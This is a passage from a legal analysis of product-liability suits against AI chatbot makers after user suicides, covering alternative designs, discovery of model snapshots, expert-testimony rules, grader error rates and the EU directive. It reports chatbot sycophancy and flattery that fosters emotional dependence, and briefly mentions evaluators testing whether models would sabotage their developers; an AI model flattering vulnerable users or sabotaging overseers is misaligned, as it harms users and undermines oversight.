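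Stricter rules for minors would have little effect on adults. In September 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing, though it would still help an adult write a story about it. If a teenager seemed suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and then the authorities if the danger was imminent. Character.AI went further that November and ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Both companies evidently accepted being less useful to minors. The new dangers are harder to assess. A teenager whose parents are the problem may be less safe once the parents know, and other teenagers may stop confiding in any chatbot that reports to their parents.

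### Whether attachment is a benefit

Claimants and developers can both quote Altman's post of October 14, 2025, which the Raine complaint reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that the limits had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without such problems. He gave no numbers and didn't separate lost usefulness from lost enjoyment. ChatGPT becomes less useful to a student if it won't answer a question about *Hamlet*, but less enjoyable if its answers seem cold.

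OpenAI generally couldn't use the post to prove its point, because a party's out-of-court statement is usually hearsay when that party offers it to prove what it says. Altman or someone else would have to testify. A claimant can use the post against the company, and she would point to Altman's statement that new tools let OpenAI "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." That suggests much of the lost usefulness came from applying the same limits to everyone. Edelson PC denies that ChatGPT was ever restrictive, which makes it harder for the Raines to use the post this way.

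Users' loyalty to GPT-4o is stronger evidence of utility. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Some users described the removal as losing a friend. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and free users couldn't choose it.

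But many of those users missed the qualities that the plaintiffs call defects. Tobacco companies have made the same argument about nicotine. In *Evans*, the claimant proposed a cigarette with too little nicotine to be addictive. Lorillard replied that ordinary smokers wouldn't smoke it, and the few such brands on the market did sell poorly. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts recognized that this reasoning would give more addictive chemicals more legal protection. It decided to judge the alternative's usefulness from the standpoint of a "rational, informed consumer" whose freedom of choice was not substantially impaired by addiction.

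New York's highest court had taken the opposite view in *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008). It held that a cigarette's only utility is to satisfy smokers' desires, so claimants had to prove that light cigarettes did this as well as regular ones. A New York court that applied this reasoning to chatbots would count users' pleas for GPT-4o's return as evidence for OpenAI. A Massachusetts court might first ask how freely the user could have stopped using the chatbot.

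The Massachusetts rule may not extend that far. The court doubted that the rule would matter for other products, because most people who drink whiskey, for instance, are not addicted to it. Most people who use ChatGPT aren't attached to it either. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.03% of messages indicate heightened emotional attachment. The argument from *Evans* is therefore stronger against a companion app, whose users come for the relationship, than against a general assistant. In *Armand Fontaine vs. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2026), the same court upheld another verdict based partly on very low-nicotine cigarettes, but the appeal was mainly about punitive damages and didn't extend the rule.

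Attachment to a chatbot is also very different from nicotine dependence. A widow who enjoys an evening conversation with a companion app gets something of value, and a court should probably count it. The court should give less weight to a user's distress at losing the chatbot, since a product that isolates people would cause that distress too. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT tried to separate the benefit from the isolation in a 2025 trial with 981 people. After four weeks, those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialized less. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

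A middle design exists here as well. Platformer reports that OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to thank a user who says he prefers it to people, and to gently affirm the value of human company. The widow could keep her conversation under that design.

*Evans* also helps claimants with causation. Marie Evans had tried a supposedly less harmful cigarette and disliked it, so Lorillard argued that a safer design would not have saved her. The court ruled that a claimant doesn't have to prove she would have used the alternative. In Massachusetts, that ruling would weaken a developer's argument that an attached user would have left for a warmer chatbot.

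### A risk-utility table for two alternatives

The table compares two changes to a chatbot like GPT-4o. The hard stop shows a crisis number and ends the conversation when a classifier detects suicidal thoughts. The middle design withholds dangerous information, keeps talking and offers to connect the user to a person.

| Effect | Hard stop | Basis | Middle design | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after detection | None in that conversation | Follows from the design | Perhaps half as many | Data: OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 |
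| Harmless conversations affected | Perhaps millions ended each week | Guess from assumed error rates | As many, but only with an offer of help | Guess |
| Distress at the response | Some users feel rejected | Data: a few interviews | Probably less | Guess |
| Users who then reach a person | A minority | Data: people searching online | Probably more | Guess |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Probably lower | Guess | Little change | Guess |
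| Lost function | Fiction, nursing, grief | Follows from the design | Mainly dangerous details | Follows from the design |
| Price | Close to nothing | Follows from the design | High if people check every alert | Rough estimate |
| Deaths | Unknown | Guess | Unknown | Guess |

The last row matters most and would be the hardest to fill in. Suppose that Altman's 1,500 deaths a week all occurred among the 1.2 million users at risk in the earlier illustration, or about one death per 800 users. By the earlier sample-size formula, a trial would need about 280,000 users at risk on each design to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths, and no ethics board would let a company wait for those deaths in order to count them.

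The difference in the fourth row is much easier to detect. If 5% of users contacted a crisis line under one design and 7% under the other, a study would need about 2,200 users on each. A company could compare two designs that clinicians already consider acceptable and count how many users tapped the button to call. Over a million people at risk use OpenAI's product each week, so the company could recruit enough users in a day.

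## Access to the evidence, the burden of proof and expert testimony

Only OpenAI could run that comparison, because nobody else has access to its users. The defendant also holds most of the evidence that could prove a safer design existed. A claimant's expert has to obtain that evidence through the court, test it with methods that will withstand the other side's criticism, and then persuade a judge to let the jury hear the results.

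### What an expert needs and who has it

| What the expert needs | Who usually has it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's conversations | The user's account and the developer | The user may have deleted some of them |
| The model snapshot behind each message | Model developer | The company may have retired or deleted it |
| The system prompt and stored memories | App maker | Both change often, with no public record |
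| Classifier scores and thresholds | Whoever runs the classifier | The company may keep scores only briefly |
| Other users' conversations | App maker or model developer | Privacy |
| Internal experiments and saved checkpoints | Model developer | Trade secrets |
| Computing time | Model developer and cloud companies | Cost |

When an app runs on another company's model, each company holds part of this evidence. A claimant who has sued only one of them needs a subpoena to get anything from the other.

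Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The federal rules and California's both let a party test and sample electronic information as well as copy it, so an expert can ask to run a model without receiving a copy of its weights. The developer could load the old snapshot of the model onto its own machines and let the expert send it messages through a private connection.

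Judges weigh the value of such a request against its cost, which here would be modest. Suppose an expert replays 200 conversations of 50 turns each, ten times on each of two versions of a chatbot. That would produce 200,000 answers, and if the model reads an average of 20,000 tokens before each one, it would read 4 billion tokens. OpenAI charged outside developers $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o to read text. At that price, the test would cost about $10,000, plus a little more for the answers. The company's engineers would also have to rebuild the old system around the model, which might cost more than the test.

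Discovery generally covers only what already exists. A claimant can ask for the checkpoint, data and code from a training run, but a judge is unlikely to make the developer train a new model for her.

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. In federal court, though, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic information was unfavorable only if the company meant to keep it from the other side. A plaintiff's lawyer should therefore write to the developer early, asking it to preserve the model snapshot, the prompts and the classifier scores. OpenAI was already facing about a dozen suits over ChatGPT when it announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, so it would have trouble excusing the loss of GPT-4o's weights.

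### How courts have handled similar demands

The biggest dispute over chat records comes from the copyright suits that *The New York Times*, other publishers and authors brought against OpenAI. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. That November, she ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of them were relevant to the case and offered to search for those that were. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the November order in January 2026.

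A family suing over a suicide could ask for a similar sample. If one conversation in 2,000 concerned suicide, 20 million would include about 10,000 such conversations. That would be enough to tell a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate if two versions had each handled half of them. But the privacy objection would be much stronger, because people reveal more when they write about wanting to die than when they ask for a news article, and the details of their lives can identify them even after their names are removed. The developer could grade the conversations on its own servers, under rules both sides had agreed on, and disclose only the counts. OpenAI's researchers already replay conversations on that scale to predict how new models will behave.

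In the same litigation, OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on machines it controlled. In November 2024, after the plaintiffs' side had spent more than 150 hours searching, the newspapers said that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one machine. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the plaintiffs had requested. An expert who tests a chatbot on an opponent's machines should keep a separate copy of every result.

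In the Toyota cases, the company had to let its opponents examine its source code. One case concerned a 2005 Camry that sped out of control in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. The claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, and his team studied the engine's code for more than a year in a guarded room without internet access. NASA engineers had already examined the code and found no electronic fault that explained such accidents. Barr testified that the failure of one software task could leave the throttle open without triggering the car's safeguards. He also said the computer lacked the error-checking memory NASA had been told it contained.

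Barr couldn't prove which fault had occurred in that crash, because the software had left no record of it. The jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* still found for the claimants in October 2013. That same month, James Selna, a federal judge in California, let another Camry case proceed even though the experts couldn't identify the exact fault. These decisions help claimants who can show that a design could fail in the way alleged but can't reconstruct every step.

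A chatbot case differs from the Camry case in two ways. An expert would learn very little from reading the software that runs a language model, because the behavior comes from the weights, so the expert has to run the model. However, a chatbot usually leaves a word-for-word record of what it did, which the driver of the Camry did not have.

The social media cases have relied more on company documents. In the Los Angeles trial that ended in the March 2026 verdict, the plaintiff's lawyers questioned executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, about what their companies knew about how features such as endless feeds affect children. The jury decided whether the companies had been negligent, so the plaintiff did not have to prove a safer alternative design as a separate element.

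School districts in the related federal litigation describe a study that came closer to testing an alternative. They allege in filings that in a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that the company then ended the research. Meta responded that it stopped because the method was flawed. A study in which people give up the whole product can't show which feature caused the harm, but a chatbot company that had run a similar trial with memory switched off would have much better evidence than any outside expert could produce.

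Experiments that never reached customers may also matter. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* covers a suit in which authors accuse the software company Databricks of copying their books. Judge Charles Breyer let them pursue a claim about books allegedly used in a model's early development but not in its training. The magistrate judge also let them question five witnesses under oath beyond the usual ten. A claimant in an injury case might similarly want to question the engineers who tried a safer version and dropped it.

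A claimant who obtains evidence from the defendant can't necessarily show it to whomever she likes. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2025), artists suing the makers of image generators wanted to show the companies' highly confidential material to their chosen expert, the computer scientist Ben Zhao. A magistrate judge refused, and the district judge left her order in place. The companies had an obvious reason to object, since Zhao is known for building tools that disrupt image generators trained on artists' work without permission. But the people who best understand how a model goes wrong are often those who work on attacking, fixing or competing with such models, so a claimant may have to replace her best expert with someone less threatening to the defendant.

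A recent ruling makes it easier for outsiders to examine a case. In February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. She ordered their release on December 8, except for material such as advice on weapons, and rejected OpenAI's argument based on a federal law on stored communications. The ruling concerns public access, since the plaintiffs already had the records, but once the conversations are public, researchers who work for neither side can replay them to other models.

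### Whether outside assessors could supply the evidence

In late 2026, two developers gave outsiders unusual access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could work inside the company much as employees do. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

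An assessor's published report is hearsay if a claimant offers it to prove that its findings are true, but her expert may rely on it if specialists in the field normally rely on such reports. She could also use it to prove that the company had received a warning. She could subpoena the assessor to testify, though a federal judge may quash a subpoena that demands an unretained expert's opinions about a study that neither side requested. The company's right to redact the report could also cause trouble, because the details it considers confidential, such as how it weighted the rewards in training, may be the ones that define the alternative design.

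Ramakrishnan doubts that such organizations can fill the need for independent experts. Former employees of AI companies founded many of them, and some may still own shares in those companies. The organizations also depend on the companies for access, so testifying for a grieving family could cut off their main source of information. He notes that academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. The four organizations are also known mainly for studying deception, autonomy and models' internal workings. Their reports may cover in detail whether a model would sabotage its developer but not how it responds to a suicidal teenager.

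### The rules for expert testimony

In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to decide whether the jury should hear an expert. Since an amendment in December 2023, the side offering the expert has had to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, and uses reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.

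In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that courts judge the reliability of an expert's method by asking whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judge Brown (2025) stresses in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc* that this inquiry is flexible and the factors are not a checklist.

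The table applies the factors to three kinds of evidence.

| Factor | Ablation | Benchmark comparison | Small-scale retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can test it | Yes, by rerunning both versions | Yes, while both products are available | Yes, with the expert's data and code |
| Published research | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive for skills, thin for conduct |
| Error rate | From sampling and grading | The same, plus any gap between the test and the product | The same as an ablation, plus random seeds and an unknown error from scaling up |
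| Standards | A plan written before testing | The benchmark's own rules | None that experts agree on |
| General acceptance | Strong | Strong for skills, weaker for safety | Weak for predicting a larger model's conduct |

Ablations should usually be admissible, because developers rely on them too. xAI used them to explain Grok's behavior, and Meta presented them in its defense in a copyright suit. Opposing counsel will do better to argue that the test did not match the product. If the expert used the wrong system prompt or left out the user's memories, a judge could decide that the results do not apply to the product, even though the method is sound.

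A court may admit a benchmark comparison as proof that a safer product existed but exclude it as proof that a particular change would have prevented the claimant's harm. For example, an expert who ran a public test on several models through an API can report how those models responded, but needs much more evidence to tell the jury how the consumer apps would have responded to the claimant.

Small-scale retraining is the most vulnerable of the three to exclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals at work, and some of his experts relied on studies in which scientists injected infant mice with huge doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the experts' testimony because the gap between the data and their conclusions was too great. An expert who retrains a model with 410 million weights and testifies about ChatGPT is open to the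 same objection. The expert would be safer testifying only that rewarding a model based on users' ratings *can* make it more sycophantic, and using the company's documents to connect that finding to its product.

The coordinated suits against OpenAI are in a California state court, where *Daubert* does not apply. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a judge there excludes opinions that are speculative or rely on unsuitable material, but must not choose between competing experts. California also requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted before a jury hears about it. No court seems to have decided whether a replay test is that kind of technique. A claimant's lawyer could argue that it isn't, because it only involves entering a prompt and recording the output.

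### Untested ideas and designs on the market

In February 2025, a federal magistrate judge in Dallas barred two experts from testifying about a safer forklift design, finding that their alternatives were "speculative concepts," according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Finds Alternative Design Ideas Speculative, Bars Testimony* (2025). In what appears to be the same case, *Sneed v. Crown Equipment Corporation* (2026), the Fifth Circuit affirmed in a few lines both the exclusion of two experts and the judgment for the manufacturer.

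A plaintiff whose expert is excluded often loses the case without a trial. In *Hickcox v. Hyster-Yale Group, Inc.*, the federal district court in Kansas excluded the expert of a man whose arm a forklift had crushed, and therefore gave judgment to the manufacturer. *From Credibility to Admissibility* (Brothers, Murin and Mithani, 2025) describes a similar defeat for a customer who said that hot liquid had burst out of her blender, in which the court excluded all of her expert's opinions. But judges do admit design experts. In a 2023 Fifth Circuit appeal, Honda objected that a Texas trial judge had let the plaintiffs' experts testify.

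*Ferlito* offers claimants a way to avoid the problem. Joseph Ferlito was hanging up a maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, when its head came off and hit his nose and eye. His expert, Mark Lehnert, said that the manufacturer should have fixed the head to the handle with a metal pin as well as glue. Lehnert had no engineering degree, cited no technical articles and hadn't tested his design. Brown let him testify because other mauls on sale already had such a pin, and earlier New York decisions did not require an expert to test a design that was already on the market.

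By that reasoning, an expert could propose a chatbot's previous version, or parental controls that a competitor already offered, without building anything. The argument is easiest to make for a separate feature, because anyone can see what a pin does in an axe and most people can understand a session limit. It is weaker when the expert wants the defendant to borrow only part of another company's model.

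An expert who proposes something new, such as a classifier that reads the whole conversation, is closer to the forklift experts. Trying a rough version on the claimant's transcript might take a few weeks, but it will make the proposal sound much less speculative.

### Experts who use language models

After finishing his report, Lehnert asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer's head, and was "quite amazed" that it agreed with him. Brown saw no problem, since Lehnert had formed his opinion from decades of experience and had not relied on the answer. Brown contrasted this with *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), in which a federal court in Minnesota excluded an expert whose declaration cited articles that ChatGPT had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a case with a more lenient initial ruling, which admitted an expert's opinions even though he had failed to check the sources in his report,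 and left the other side to question him about it.

Expert testimony raises a harder issue when a language model does part of the measuring. Nearly all large tests of chatbots use a model to grade the answers, so a ruling against this would make most research on chatbot safety difficult to use in court. The copyright suit against Databricks and its subsidiary Mosaic may produce one of the first rulings. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports the defendants' argument that prompting ChatGPT and repeating its opinion on whether a model had memorized books doesn't make someone an expert. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that in August a proposed class of authors, apparently in the same case, replied that their expert's use of a model as a grader easily met the standard.

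There is no outcome yet. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Breyer moved the hearing on the experts from October 30 to December 18, 2026.

The two sides are describing different uses of a model. If a witness asks ChatGPT for a conclusion and repeats it, nobody can cross-examine the reasoning. If an expert writes a grading standard, has a model apply it to thousands of answers and checks a sample against human graders, the work looks much more like ordinary laboratory work, and the method has an error rate that the opposing party can examine.

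That error rate can change the result of a case. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose that the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly marks 1% of good answers. True failure rates of 2% and 0.5% would then be measured as 2.6% and 1.4%. An alternative that cut failures to a quarter would appear to cut them by less than half. A claimant who could have shown that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented her harm might lose because of the grader. If clinicians had also graded a random sample, her expert could estimate s and f, and recover the true rates with

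p = (m − f) / (s − f).

The grader may be more accurate on one design's answers than on the other's, so the sample that people check should include answers from both. Courts should hesitate to admit testimony under Rule 702 when the expert reports only the grader's raw scores, with no human check.

### Relaxing the burden of proof

If a legislature or court thinks that proving a safer alternative design existed is too much to ask of an injured person, it can change what that person has to prove. California, for example, makes the manufacturer justify a design that caused harm. A legislature or court can also make the defendant produce evidence, or penalize a company for not having any.

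Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behavior alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. Encouraging a user's suicide would meet both definitions. The rule would spare the claimant an expensive search for an expert on carelessness, though she would still have to prove that the behavior caused the injury. It would be hard to adopt in Texas without legislation, because the state's safer-alternative requirement also applies to negligence claims based on a product's defective design.

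The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) combines several of these approaches. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states had until the same date to write it into national law. If a country is late, people there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although their courts must interpret existing law in line with it where possible. Older chatbots remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

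Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, as long as the claimant has shown that whatever is presumed is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

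A European claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. An alternative can still be useful evidence, but under the directive a product isn't defective solely because a better one, including an update, was already on sale or came later. The Raines' comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 would therefore not be enough by itself.

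The directive's state-of-the-art defense is narrower than the American version. A developer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defense fails if the defect was discoverable but nobody knew how to fix it. Researchers had described sycophancy well before GPT-4o, so OpenAI could hardly use this defense against a claim about flattery. For a hosted chatbot, the relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the product. Member states may also remove the defense for particular kinds of products.

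US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. For design claims, it follows section 2(b), so the claimant would have to prove a reasonable alternative design. The bill would settle whether an AI system is a product, but it would do little for a claimant who knows that a model behaved badly and can't get the evidence to show what design should have replaced it. A claimant in Florida would often be better off under state law.

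The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would leave each state's test for design defects in place and add a list of factors. These include whether people could realistically have stopped the model, and whether the developer had tested it independently before release and again after major changes. Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer that fell short on those factors. The developer also could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted unexpectedly.

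The bill's most useful provision for experts would require a developer to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years after releasing a model. If the developer failed to produce them, a court could infer that they were unfavorable to it, without finding that it had meant to hide anything. But the list of records does not mention the weights, so an expert might receive every test report and still be unable to test the model. The inference would also apply only to the bill's own factors, so in Texas a claimant whose evidence had disappeared would still have to prove a safer alternative design.

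A court could examine the developer's process as well as its product. One such proposal, developed for copyright claims against AI platforms, would make a company liable if a reasonable alternative design, policy or procedure would have reduced the harm. Judges would consider whether the company had tried to break its own safeguards, filtered requests and answers, and cut off people who repeatedly misused the system. They might also treat a refusal to let outside researchers study the model as unreasonable.

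If applied to injuries, this approach would cover Ramakrishnan's example of a company with too few people reading flagged conversations. The claimant could propose more reviewers without treating staffing as part of the model. She would still need to show that more reviewers would have read the right conversation in time. It would also still be hard to establish what was possible on a given date in a secretive industry.

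### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer can avoid creating some of this evidence by not looking for problems, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to look. A company that tests its model thoroughly can point to its diligence, but it also creates documents showing that the model could cause harm and that the company knew. Those documents can help a claimant prove causation, and may expose the company to punitive damages, which can far exceed the victim's loss. Makers of drugs and cars have a similar incentive, but regulators can require them to run tests, and Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI.

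The *Raine* complaint shows how companies could have an incentive not to test for harm or publish the results. Some of the family's best numbers come from a table of test results that OpenAI chose to publish. If the allegations about Project Mercury are true, Meta stopped its research after finding evidence of harm, though the filings don't prove that it did so for fear of lawsuits.

As Ramakrishnan points out, the need to prove causation in injury law can give a developer an advantage for publishing a model's weights instead of hosting it. A hosted model leaves logs that connect it to an injury, whereas someone harmed with a downloaded copy may never learn which model was involved. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk even though it is the more dangerous way to release a model. Copyright law has a similar problem, because a platform that supervises its users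 closely may become responsible for what they copy, while one that releases a model and leaves its users unsupervised is harder to sue.

Making liability strict would not solve this. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of harm becomes even more damaging when the claimant doesn't have to prove fault, and evidence that the company knew about the harm would still increase the damages. His own malfunction rule has a related drawback. A claimant who can win without proving carelessness has less reason to search the company's files, so the public learns less. He thinks claimants will keep searching anyway because proof of wrongdoing brings larger awards. The first suits support this view. In many of them, the claimants accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o through its safety tests, an allegation their lawyers would hardly have needed if a bad transcript were enough for them.

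A duty to keep records has a loophole, because a company that never ran a test has no records to keep. The model bill partly closes it by counting inadequate testing against the developer. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures add damages or penalties for a company that is successfully sued and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. For catastrophic harms, he would also consider penalties for a developer that omitted a specific precaution used by a comparable competitor, if the omission was plausibly a cause of the harm. Competitors' precautions would then set a legal standard instead of serving only as evidence.

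He doubts that any of this would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt and have independent parties check the work. Such a duty would also help claimants if it covered the relevant behavior. For example, if developers had to test long conversations with simulated teenagers in crisis before each release, and save the model snapshot with the results, a family's expert would have most of what they now have to fight for in court.
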